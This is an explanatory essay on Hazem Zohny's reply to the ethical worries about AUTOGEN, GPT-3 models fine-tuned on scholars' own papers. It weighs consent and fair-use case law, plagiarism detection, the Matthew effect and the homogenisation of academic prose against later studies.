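# Hazem Zohny's "Reimagining Scholarship": a reply to the ethical worries about AUTOGEN, a language model trained on a scholar's own papers

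## What was AUTOGEN, and which worries did Zohny answer?

AUTOGEN, short for "AI Unique Tailored Output GENerator", is a set of four language models that write academic prose in the style of particular scholars. The bioethicists Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu, with two co-authors, made the models by training OpenAI's GPT-3 further on their own published papers. They presented the models in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2023, along with a list of harms such models might cause.

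Hazem Zohny, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, responded in the same issue with a four-page commentary, *Reimagining Scholarship* (2023). He addressed five of the worries, arguing that at least some have answers and that one or two of the feared changes might be worth accepting for their benefits. Much of his argument depends on an assumption about who trains a model on whose papers.

### The models and the test

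A large language model is a program that has learned the patterns of a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu explain in *Ethically Speaking* (2023), a piece for general readers, that its one basic operation is to predict the most likely next word, or piece of a word, from all the text before it. To write a paragraph, the program predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Likely text isn't always true, which is one reason such models sometimes make up facts and references.

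Fine-tuning starts from a finished model. The user chooses a smaller set of texts and has the model predict the words in them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers when a prediction is wrong. After enough rounds, the output leans towards the vocabulary, layout and habits of argument in those texts. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a version that trains only the last few layers of the network on the new material, so that the model keeps its general knowledge. A model fine-tuned on a philosopher's papers is therefore still mostly the general model, and how far its output moves towards the philosopher's writing depends partly on how much the philosopher has written. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, grant that personalization is a matter of degree, and that with few papers to learn from,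 a model falls back on the patterns and biases of its general training.

Three of the four AUTOGEN models were each trained on one author's papers (Porsdam Mann's, Earp's or Savulescu's), and the fourth was trained on the papers of all three. The makers used only articles on which they were first authors, since they had largely written those themselves. They then gave the models the title and abstract of a real or invented paper and had them draft the introduction. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) report in *AUTOGEN* that the quality of the drafts varied more than with the base model (GPT-3 without the extra training), but that many drafts beat the base model's in format, style, overall quality and new ideas. They thought the models more promising for prose than for ideas. The drafts also tended to trail off as they got longer.

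AUTOGEN's makers judged the drafts themselves, informally. This had an advantage, because few people could tell better than Savulescu whether a draft sounds like him. But people may favor models they built and writing that sounds like their own, and an informal reading offers little protection against either bias.

The greater variance also matters, because a model can produce many drafts that beat GPT-3's without being better on average. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of five is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A model with the same mean as GPT-3 and twice the spread would therefore give its user a better best draft and a worse worst one. That is probably an improvement for an expert in the field who reads all five, but much less useful to a beginner who can't tell the good draft from the bad one.

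Comparing AUTOGEN with plain GPT-3 also doesn't show where the improvement came from. Bioethics papers share a format and a tone, so training on almost any bioethicist's papers might make a model better at drafting introductions. To show that Earp's own papers made the difference for Earp, one would want a control model given the same amount of training on another bioethicist's work. The experiment is best taken as a proof of principle, as its makers called it. It showed that fine-tuning on a few scholars' papers is feasible and can yield introductions that those scholars find better than the general model's, but it leaves open how much better, how reliably, and for which scholars.

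The makers later built new versions on GPT-3.5, which is GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions in a chat. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, they expected no large change and saw none, apart from two gains. The newer models kept to a suitable format more consistently and trailed off less, and they better handled requests that departed from the original title-and-abstract pattern. The follow-up experiments were still running at the time, so this too is more an impression than a measurement.

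### The makers' own list of worries

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expected such models to raise productivity and help build consensus, and thought they might preserve writing styles and cultural traditions. They also suggested that the models could help academics who find writing difficult after illness or with age, and that a scholar who produces the same amount in less time could take a four-day week.

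Their list of worries was longer. Such models might make academic output less diverse, violate privacy and intellectual property rights, and make plagiarism or fraud easier. Established scholars might gain the most because they have more papers to train on. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect: people who already have an advantage tend to gain the most from something new. In *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, Erler (2023) highlights another of their concerns, that researchers under pressure to publish would produce ever more papers of barely publishable quality.

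AUTOGEN's makers left open questions about credit and blame, since a person who publishes a model's harmful text seems fully to blame for it but seems to deserve less than full credit for publishing its excellent text. They also left open whether licensing agreements can settle who counts as an author, and whether people whose papers were used in the training should count as co-authors.

The ethical worries Zohny answers came from the people who built AUTOGEN. They raised them in the article that introduced the models, where they also argued that the models could be a potent form of academic enhancement if scholars dealt with the problems properly. Both sides want to use these models, and they disagree only about how serious some of the drawbacks are and whether some of them are drawbacks at all.

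### The commentary and its author

The *American Journal of Bioethics* builds issues around a long "target article", whose authors can reply to the short responses printed with it, called open peer commentaries. The AUTOGEN article is on pages 28 to 41 of volume 23, issue 10, and Zohny's commentary, published on 9 October 2023, is on pages 96 to 99. AUTOGEN's makers, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, published their reply online in February 2024 and in print that March. They discuss eight commentaries and count Zohny's among the four that did most to explore the models' positive potential.

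Most of the others were warier. Erler, for example, started from the makers' worry that scholars would come to write alike, and added the more serious worry that they would come to think alike. Zohny mostly argued against such worries. The format left him less than a page for each one, references included, so his arguments are sketches, hedged with "could" and "may". It would be unfair to judge them as finished proofs, but they can still have flaws.

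Zohny had been writing about generative AI for most of that year. *Ethics of generative AI* (Zohny, McMillan and King, 2023), an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, appeared in January, when he was at the University of Otago in New Zealand. He had written his doctorate there on human enhancement, and AUTOGEN's makers also present their models as human enhancement. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, where he is a senior research fellow, he now works on the ethics of advanced AI, particularly in healthcare. He has also written with members of the AUTOGEN group, including Porsdam Mann and Earp. *Generative AI and medical ethics* (Zohny, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), their survey of the state of the debate, came out in January 2024, a few weeks before the makers' reply.

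His projects of 2025 put language models to work on ethics itself. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, had OpenAI's o3 model play panels of six characters, among them a consequentialist and an intensive-care nurse, who debated how to ration ventilators in a crisis. He ran the debate twice and swapped two of the six characters in between. Both panels chose the same policy, a weighted lottery that never takes a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another, but they reached it by different arguments. (The paper also mentions a Microsoft toolkit called AutoGen, which has nothing to do with AUTOGEN.)

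That summer Zohny also led *Practically Prompted* (2025), an experiment on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog to test whether a model could do more than mimic the blog's style. For each post, o3 picked a recent news story and wrote an ethical analysis of it, which the blog published unedited with a short human comment. After four posts, the Uehiro Oxford Institute reported on the series' page that the model was good at choosing stories and fast at synthesis, but that it referenced poorly, tended to use neat three-part frameworks without justifying them, and lacked the personal voice that draws many readers to commentary. In both projects Zohny steered a general model with instructions and did not fine-tune one on anyone's papers, so the 2023 commentary is still the place to look for his views on models like AUTOGEN.

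### Personalized, impersonator and bespoke models

Zohny begins the commentary by granting that language models can speed up drafting and editing, make academic work more accessible to scholars whose first language is not English, and instantly produce counterarguments to a draft. He then turns to the choice of training material. The makers of AUTOGEN had concentrated on the personalized model, which a scholar fine-tunes on his or her own writings. Zohny points out that a scholar could instead use the writings of a prolific, established author, which gives what he calls an "impersonator" model, or a blend of leading publications on a topic, which gives a "bespoke" model.

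The same model can be personalized or an impersonator, depending on who uses it. One trained on Savulescu's papers is personalized when Savulescu writes with it and an impersonator when a doctoral student does. AUTOGEN's makers had already seen this possibility. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu note that nothing prevents other people from putting any articles they like into the training set, and they give this as an example of misuse, alongside style theft. Zohny adds that impersonation might also do some good.

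Zohny discusses five topics, which are consent to the use of publications, the Matthew effect, homogenization (different people's writing or ideas becoming more alike), plagiarism, and instrumentalization and alienation, which he treats together. By instrumentalization he means reducing scholars to operators of a machine, and by alienation he means scholars losing their connection to the creative side of their work. AUTOGEN's makers had only touched on this last topic, and Zohny goes well beyond what they wrote about it.

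Allowing impersonator and bespoke models changes most of these arguments. Zohny's answer to the Matthew effect depends on them, because a junior scholar with two papers can't make much of a personalized model but can train a model on a professor's two hundred. Consent becomes a harder problem, because an impersonator model draws on the work of someone who may never have heard of the project, while scholars who train a model on their own papers have at most co-authors and publishers to think about. Plagiarism gets harder too, particularly what Zohny calls semantic plagiarism, in which a writer rewords someone's idea without citing it, since the ideas in the training set now belong to other people. If a whole generation trains models on the same few admired authors, its prose may well converge faster than if everyone had used their own papers. Only the argument about instrumentalization and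 alienation is unaffected, because a sufficiently capable model could take over a scholar's work whatever papers it was trained on.

The AUTOGEN experiment gives this part of his case little support. Three of the four models were personalized, and the scholars they imitated assessed them. The fourth, trained on a mix of three authors' papers, comes closest to a bespoke model, but three colleagues' papers are far from being the leading literature on a topic. AUTOGEN's makers did not test whether a beginner writes better with an expert's model.

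Zohny does not address several of the makers' concerns, including privacy and the puzzle about credit and blame. He starts with consent, which makes sense because if a junior scholar needs a professor's permission to train a model on the professor's papers, the remedy for the Matthew effect is available only when the professor agrees.

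## May a scholar train a model on other people's papers?

Zohny thinks a scholar may generally train a model on other people's papers without asking. Copyright protects what an author has written, but a style is only a method of expressing ideas, so nobody needs permission to publish philosophy in the manner of Derek Parfit. Zohny says the same of "thinking styles", so far as anyone can identify them. He adds that training extracts concepts and trends from texts, which copyright doesn't protect either. A model that reshuffles other people's papers into something new might therefore count as "transformative", which would help its user claim fair use, the US rule that allows some unlicensed copying of protected works. He also thinks blending many texts in a model is much like the way authors have always absorbed influences without seeking consent.

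If the model happens to repeat someone's sentences, Zohny would rely on citation, peer review and plagiarism software, as journals do now. He objects only to a bad actor who has a model reword a publication and then puts their own name on the result, which he counts as plagiarism and a possible breach of copyright. He concedes that nobody knew in 2023 how the law would develop.

### From imitating to copying

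The remark about Parfit is correct, but it concerns the model's output. Training a model on Parfit requires copying his work, whereas someone imitating him by hand only has to read it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, converted them to plain text, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and trained a model to write each excerpt from a description of its content. They sum up the difference from ordinary influence as "humans read; AI systems copy". Such copying needs a licence or a legal excuse even if none of the model's output resembles the originals.

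The claim that training extracts only unprotected patterns is weaker. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the author's actual sentences. The model often retains little more than the author's general habits, but researchers have found that fine-tuned models can reproduce long passages of books.

Zohny's use of "transformative" is too generous as well. He writes as if a transformative work were free to use for the purposes named in the US statute, which include scholarship and research. Judges treat those purposes as examples and still weigh four factors:

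- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the work's market or value

Besides transformation, the purpose factor considers whether a use is commercial, which helps a doctoral student who trains a model on a professor's articles for non-commercial purposes. The factual character of scholarly writing usually helps too, but copying whole articles counts against the student. The market factor is hard to predict, because academics seldom earn anything from their articles but publishers sell them. Lawrence Spiwak, who filed a brief in one of the recent cases, argues that unlicensed copying harms the market for training data itself (reported in Jahner 2026, *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*). If he's right, a publisher wouldn't need to show that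 anyone read the student's paper instead of the professor's.

### What the courts have decided

Zohny wrote before any US court had decided whether training a language model is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled two days apart that the training before them was. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the company's tool "exceedingly transformative" and found the training fair, at least where the books weren't stolen. His finding didn't cover keeping pirated copies, and the case reportedly settled for $1.5 billion, according to the notes to Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*. The same distinction could affect scholars, since a student who takes a professor's papers from a pirate site is probably in a weaker position than one who gets them through a library.

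In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 book authors, but only because they had "made the wrong arguments" and shown too little harm to their market. He accepted that they could have argued market dilution, the theory that a flood of machine-written books can harm writers whose books were used for training by taking their sales, even if none of the new books copies a line. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Jahner that this is a mistake, because courts have historically worried about competition from substantially similar works. The disagreement matters for Zohny because, if Tushnet is right, a model that writes in a professor's style without repeating the professor's text does no harm that copyright recognizes. Under Chhabria's theory, the case for fair use gets weaker as the imitation sells better.

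On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first US appeals decision on AI training, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had built a search engine for lawyers, and its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "an ordinary copyright case" and upheld the ruling because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

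Ross's search engine answered questions with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, rather than generating text, so its users never saw a headnote. By Zohny's reasoning, that should have counted heavily in Ross's favor, because the company had used the protected text only to teach a program a pattern. Ross still lost, so evidently keeping protected text out of the output doesn't guarantee fair use when the copier is trying to win the original's customers.

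Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Jake Linford, a law professor at Florida State University, predicted before the ruling that AI companies could easily limit a Thomson Reuters win to its facts, partly because Ross hadn't needed the headnotes to build its tool. Madigan (2026) takes the opposite view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright holders. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen objects that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw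 Content Fight*.

The main question is still open for models that write. The two California decisions come from trial judges who disagreed about market harm, and the one appeals decision concerns a search engine. None of the three cases was about scholarly articles or a person fine-tuning a model on one author's work. A case on scholarship may be coming. Mossel lists a class action that Elsevier and other publishers filed against Meta in May 2026, alleging, among other things, that Meta used papers from the pirate library Sci-Hub. Fair use is also an American doctrine, and Zohny works in Oxford, where British law has a narrower set of exceptions.

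### How well a fine-tuned model can imitate

The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether imitation could harm an author's market. They chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and asked 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programs to imitate them in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

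The table gives the odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and anything higher favors the AI. The approximate share of choices that went to the AI is in brackets.

| Readers | Judging | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Likeness to the author | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Quality of writing | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Likeness to the author | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
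| General readers | Quality of writing | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. They divide the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one, which squares the ordinary odds, so 8.16 means that trained writers preferred the AI excerpt a little less than three times out of four. That's still a striking reversal, since the same group had preferred the human imitation about as often before fine-tuning.

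Fine-tuning also made the text hard to recognize as machine-written. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the $81 buys only raw text that someone still has to edit into a book. Within the range tested, the size of an author's body of work made little difference to the results, so an author doesn't have to be especially prolific to be easy to imitate.

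The human competitors were also imitators. Readers preferred the model's imitation of Atwood to a graduate student's, but they weren't asked to compare it with Atwood's own writing. That preference could plausibly lead to lost sales, but this is untested. The experiment also used literary prose, where voice is much of what readers pay for. People read a bioethics paper mainly for its argument, and writing 450 words in a convincing style is no evidence that a model can argue soundly. A cheap fine-tuned model can probably pick up a particular scholar's manner too, and detection software may fail to flag the result.

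Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that training a model on one author's works to emulate that author should not be fair use. They think the case for fair use is stronger for general-purpose models, which people use in many ways that don't threaten any particular author. They also cite the US Copyright Office, which observed that fine-tuning usually narrows a model and may bring its purpose closer to that of the original work. Zohny's argument is therefore weaker for impersonator models than for bespoke ones, which don't target a single scholar.

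### Lawful copying without consent

Even if the courts eventually allow all such training, a scholar might still have to ask permission. Zohny quickly infers that what copyright doesn't protect can be used without permission, but academic ethics has never worked that way. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, yet a scholar who takes an idea from a colleague's seminar and publishes it without credit has done something seriously wrong.

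His comparison with influence is stronger. Scholars publish so that others can use their work, and letting them veto unwelcome uses would harm criticism. But a philosopher who spends two years studying Parfit comes to understand him, can defend the arguments they borrow, and will probably cite him, whereas someone can fine-tune a model on Parfit without having read him. Parfit is also a convenient example because he died in 2017. A living professor may be writing on the same topics and for the same journals as a student who uses a model trained on the professor's papers, and readers may mistake the student's paper for the professor's thinking.

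Some scholars have already refused. Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician, put a notice on the first page of his paper forbidding anyone to use it for training AI systems. If training is fair use, his notice has little legal force in the United States. But a colleague who wants to train a model to write like Mossel can see from the notice that he objects, and pointing out that the law allows it would be a poor answer to him. A single author's objection seems to me much weaker when a model draws on hundreds of authors and imitates none of them recognizably.

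### Borrowed ideas

Zohny says nobody can plagiarize a style in the usual sense, because plagiarism means presenting someone's specific content as one's own. Journals can already check for copied wording with programs such as iThenticate. He worries more about semantic plagiarism, where someone takes only the idea, but he expects AI to help there too. He cites Jenni.ai, a writing assistant that suggests relevant articles for a highlighted passage. He thinks later models could recognize borrowed ideas and cite their sources automatically, for both authors and peer reviewers.

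Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested how often AI-written research borrows in this way. They gave 13 experts in language technology 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts rated 36% of the documents as copies of existing methods or as heavy, uncredited borrowing from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the source papers' authors, who confirmed the plagiarism in 24% of the documents. In one case the AI had renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph" and kept the rest of the method. Reviewers in an earlier study hadn't noticed the copying, but they were scoring proposals for novelty and had no reason to suspect plagiarism.

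Experts told to look for plagiarism may find too much of it, and source authors did get the scores lowered by two points or more in four cases. The confirmed figure accounts for this. Nobody had asked the AI to plagiarize, so a user could have submitted any of these documents in good faith.

The software did badly at finding sources. For the confirmed cases, the text-matching service Turnitin never found the source, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, found it once. The researchers also had GPT-4o disguise known papers, and both tools missed all 36 that were tested. Language models that could search the literature caught between 51% and 69% of a larger set. When the researchers gave the models the right source paper, the figure rose to 89%. The hard part is finding the source among millions of papers, since comparing two papers is fairly easy. Asking the AI for citations as it writes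 didn't solve the problem in preliminary trials, because it mostly cited a few well-known papers.

Finding the source has since become easier. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which six teams tried to trace each AI-written paper to the two, three or four articles it drew on, from a collection of 100,000. The best system, which searched for each sentence separately by both keywords and meaning, placed about 85% of the true sources in its top ten results, compared with 58% for a standard keyword search.

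The organizers had filtered the 200 test papers to keep their sources traceable, which a real plagiarist wouldn't do. On a second set without the filter, the best system tested found 80%, though the contest's winner didn't take part in that round. Keyword search also did well partly because technical terms in physics and computer science stay the same when a text is reworded. Arguments in ethics use more ordinary words, so I expect lower scores there. And since every paper in the contest was plagiarized, an editor can't use the results to estimate how often such a system would cast suspicion on an innocent author.

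Zohny's prediction looks better in 2026 than it did in 2025, at least for detection. Automatic citation is further off. Mossel argues that a language model keeps no record linking its sentences to the documents they came from, so any citation has to be reconstructed afterwards. He also describes how a model's report that it found no earlier version of a result can mislead an honest user into announcing the result as new, but he gives no count of how often this happens. He suggests it may become necessary to keep scientific work out of commercial models until they can attribute it reliably, which reverses Zohny's order of training first and attributing later.

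Users of impersonator models have an advantage that Zohny doesn't mention, because they know which papers went into the fine-tuning. They can compare each draft with those papers and skip the hardest part of the search. A reviewer could do the same only if the author disclosed the training set, which Zohny doesn't ask for.

### The makers' condition

In *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, AUTOGEN's makers restate Zohny's points about style and fair use without saying whether they accept them. They do think it relatively unproblematic for someone who has published little because of an impairment to train a model on the papers of a senior colleague or advisor, "with permission", and to add their own writings to the training data as they produce them. Zohny goes much further and would let any early-career researcher train on any top scholar's public work, without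 asking and for as long as they like.

AUTOGEN's makers are also stricter about credit when a model is trained on someone else's papers. They say it would be problematic for them to claim authorship of something they had produced with a model of Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who wrote another of the commentaries, and less so for Nyholm himself. They don't explain why permission matters, but their early survey results from four countries suggest a reason. People gave a writer more credit for useful text made with a personalized model than with a general one, partly because the text reflected the writer's own past skill and effort. Text made with an impersonator model would instead reflect the past skill and effort of the person it imitates.

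Getting permission also raises practical problems. Many academics have signed their copyright over to a publisher, so a professor may agree to the training without having the legal right to allow it. To train a bespoke model, the student would have to write to every author in the literature. A publisher could license its whole archive for training in one contract without asking the authors.

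## Would these models help junior scholars, and would they make academic writing uniform?

Zohny thinks that letting beginners train models on top scholars' papers, with or without those scholars' permission, "could largely neutralize" the Matthew effect that AUTOGEN's makers feared. Beginners could also use a model trained on their own writing.

### What a shared model would equalize

To take invented numbers, suppose a senior scholar writes four papers a year and a junior scholar writes one, and that models trained on their own papers multiply the senior's output by 1.5 and the junior's by 1.1. If the junior could use a model as good as the senior's, it would multiply the junior's output by 1.5 too.

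| | Senior's papers | Junior's papers | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Own-paper models | 6 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Equally good models | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Zohny's remedy brings the ratio back to four, which removes the advantage that personalized models added but leaves the one the senior already had. The junior still trails by more papers than before anyone had a model. To narrow the original ratio, a model would have to help juniors more than seniors.

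In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "Matthew effect" to a pattern in which famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. A writing model doesn't change that. A student who writes like Savulescu doesn't acquire his reputation, his contacts or his sense of which objections a reviewer will raise. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing and research teams, lists scientific capabilities, collaborative networks and institutional resources among the things that may determine who can use AI well.

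Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, suggest that models could provide the informal advice that well-connected researchers get from colleagues, such as how to design an experiment or what a field's unwritten rules are. But a model can't vouch for a researcher the way a colleague can.

AI may even make reputation matter more. In the 2.1 million preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, more complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication when authors wrote without AI, and a worse chance when they used it. Polished writing used to be a weak sign of a careful paper. If it no longer is, the researchers warn, reviewers may rely more on an author's pedigree and institution.

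The remedy looks better for scholars whose main difficulty is the writing itself. Another commentator, Varma, argued, partly from personal experience, that models could help people with impairments enter academia and help existing academics keep working. Varma also warned that some impairments make the models hard to use, and that the models' value depends largely on the user's existing skills.

In *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, AUTOGEN's makers agree and call for research on making the models more accessible. They also think fairness is a reason to let scholars with impairments take credit for what their personalized models produce, even when the models do most of the work.

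### Who has gained from AI writing tools

Since ChatGPT's release, junior researchers who use AI appear to have increased their output more than senior researchers who use it. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They counted researchers as AI users if words typical of AI writing became more common in their titles and abstracts, and matched them with similar researchers whose writing showed no such change.

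By 2025, AI use was associated with a 72% increase in publications relative to the comparison group. The increase was about 82% for researchers within seven years of their first publication and 64% for more senior researchers. It was 97% in countries linguistically distant from English, such as China and Japan, and 57% in English-speaking countries.

If the career-stage figures applied to the invented pair above, the senior scholar's output would rise to about 6.6 papers a year and the junior scholar's to 1.8. The ratio between them would fall from 4 to 3.6, but the gap would grow from 3 papers a year to 4.7.

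Average journal rank changed much less than the number of papers. It rose by about 1.5% for senior researchers and didn't change significantly for junior ones, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The study wasn't an experiment, so people who took up AI may have had more work ready to publish. When Filimonovic and colleagues identified AI users from single-authored papers only, the overall increase in papers for 2025 dropped to 52%.

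*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) examined over two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. AI-written text increased more when the corresponding author, who usually oversees the paper, was junior, less published or less cited. It also increased more at lower-ranked institutions. But greater use was associated with only modestly higher output.

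Language seems to matter at least as much as seniority. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more preprints after they started using AI, depending on the archive. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. Such gains don't always close existing gaps in output. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Kwon and Yang, who found that native English speakers in computer science still published more than non-native speakers.

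Most of these researchers probably used general models such as ChatGPT, which don't imitate a particular scholar. Junior scholars may therefore be getting much of the leveling Zohny wanted without training a model on anyone's papers. A beginner who can get most of the benefit that way has less reason to use a professor's work without permission. The makers' fear also looks weaker, because they assumed that the most useful model would be trained on its user's own papers.

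### Uniform prose and clear prose

AUTOGEN's makers also worried that personalized models would make writing styles converge, hold back each writer's development, and leave texts less authentic and less enjoyable. Zohny thinks these worries matter mainly outside academia. He argues that academic writing exists to spread knowledge and is notoriously hard to read, so losing some variety might be acceptable if papers became clearer. He would welcome a uniform, direct style in applied ethics, which tries to clarify concepts and show how values conflict.

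Zohny may underrate how much voice matters in his own field, since one complaint about o3's posts for the Practical Ethics blog was that they lacked it. Journal articles depend less on voice than blog posts do, so losing some of it there could still be worthwhile if the papers do get clearer.

So far, the evidence points the other way. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, analyzed 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025. They flagged 1,701 abstracts from the last two years as probably AI-influenced, because each contained at least four words, such as "enhance" and "underscore", whose use had jumped since ChatGPT. The flagged abstracts needed a higher reading level than the rest, even though their sentences were about one word shorter. One of the measures was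 the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Cutting one word per sentence lowers the grade by 0.39, so longer words must have raised it by more than that. The selection method may explain part of this. In a 200-word abstract, replacing four one-syllable words with three-syllable words adds 0.04 syllables per word, which raises the grade by about half a point.

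In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by measuring every paper, whether or not its authors seemed to have used AI. They analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where lower scores mean harder text, the typical paper fell from 28.3 in 2023 to 18.6 in 2026. The decline began before authors could have used ChatGPT, so the researchers think AI sped it up but didn't start it.

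The CHI papers didn't become more uniform. A measure of vocabulary variety rose by 19% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, and sentence lengths stayed irregular. Papers began sharing more four-word phrases in 2021, but the overlap had returned to its historical level by 2026. The writing did get harder to read, so in this field, at least, neither Zohny's hope nor the makers' fear came true.

Readability formulas are crude because they count words and syllables and don't measure how well an argument is organized. A scholar can also ask a model for plain prose, or fine-tune one on the work of an unusually clear writer. But many scholars evidently don't publish plainer prose when they use AI. Kusumegi and colleagues also found more complex writing in AI-assisted abstracts in all three archives they studied.

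In ethics, losing qualifiers such as "may" and "suggest" could do more harm than adding long words. "This policy wrongs patients" needs a stronger argument than "this policy may wrong patients". Sanger and Maurer's flagged abstracts contained fewer of these qualifiers, although Kosch and colleagues found no such change at CHI.

### Getting a personal style back

Scholars who care about their voice could edit it back into a draft, but this seems to work only partly. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people write texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some from scratch and some by editing a model's draft. Editing moved the drafts towards each writer's style, but they remained closer to the model's style than to the writer's unaided work. They were also more alike than texts written without AI.

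The participants felt that the edited texts represented their style just as well. That could make the problem hard to correct, since people have little reason to keep editing a text that already sounds like them. But they only had to spend two minutes on each edit, and scholars usually spend much longer on a paper.

Giving a general model a few writing samples has limits too. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o, could imitate the styles of 400 ordinary writers. With five samples from each writer, the models imitated news articles and emails better than blogs and forum posts, and adding more samples helped little.

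Fine-tuning worked much better in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with literary authors. A personalized model may therefore protect a scholar's style better than an ordinary chatbot does, though an impersonator model offers no such protection. AUTOGEN might thus ease one of its makers' own worries.

### Whether ideas converge

Erler accepts that personalized models may help preserve style but doubts that they'd do the same for thought. Copying someone's reasoning is much harder than copying their prose, and even a fine-tuned model gets most of its training from other people's writing. Because a few large companies dominate the market, many ethicists may ask the same model which issues a new technology raises and get the same list, tilted towards whatever was already popular in the literature.

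Erler thinks pressure to publish would make this convergence worse. Scholars with less time to develop their own ideas would ask models for more, and the resulting increase in papers would add to the pressure. He grants that convergence can be useful if it draws researchers to an especially important problem, and that users can ask models for neglected topics or unorthodox views.

Zohny's defense of uniform style doesn't answer this objection. Later in the commentary, he lists "excessive convergence of ideas" among the risks of more automated scholarship, along with the loss of speculative and heterodox research.

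Research topics haven't generally narrowed so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of pairs of papers and reports that topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics after 2022. It fell in computer science, which the researchers attribute to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that scientists have published across a wider range of fields since 2022, and that papers have become less concentrated in a small set of topics. That study is descriptive, so it can't show that AI caused the change.

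Other results give Erler more support. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, examined 69,209 papers in health informatics. The AI-assisted papers each covered fewer topics and stayed closer to the typical language of those topics, though they cited a wider range of work. This might reflect a clearer focus or a loss of variety. *More of the same?* (2026) reports that more papers now contain passages similar in meaning to passages in other papers, and that the increase was largest while AI writing was spreading rapidly. But the trend began before these tools existed, and the researchers compared passages, not papers' main ideas.

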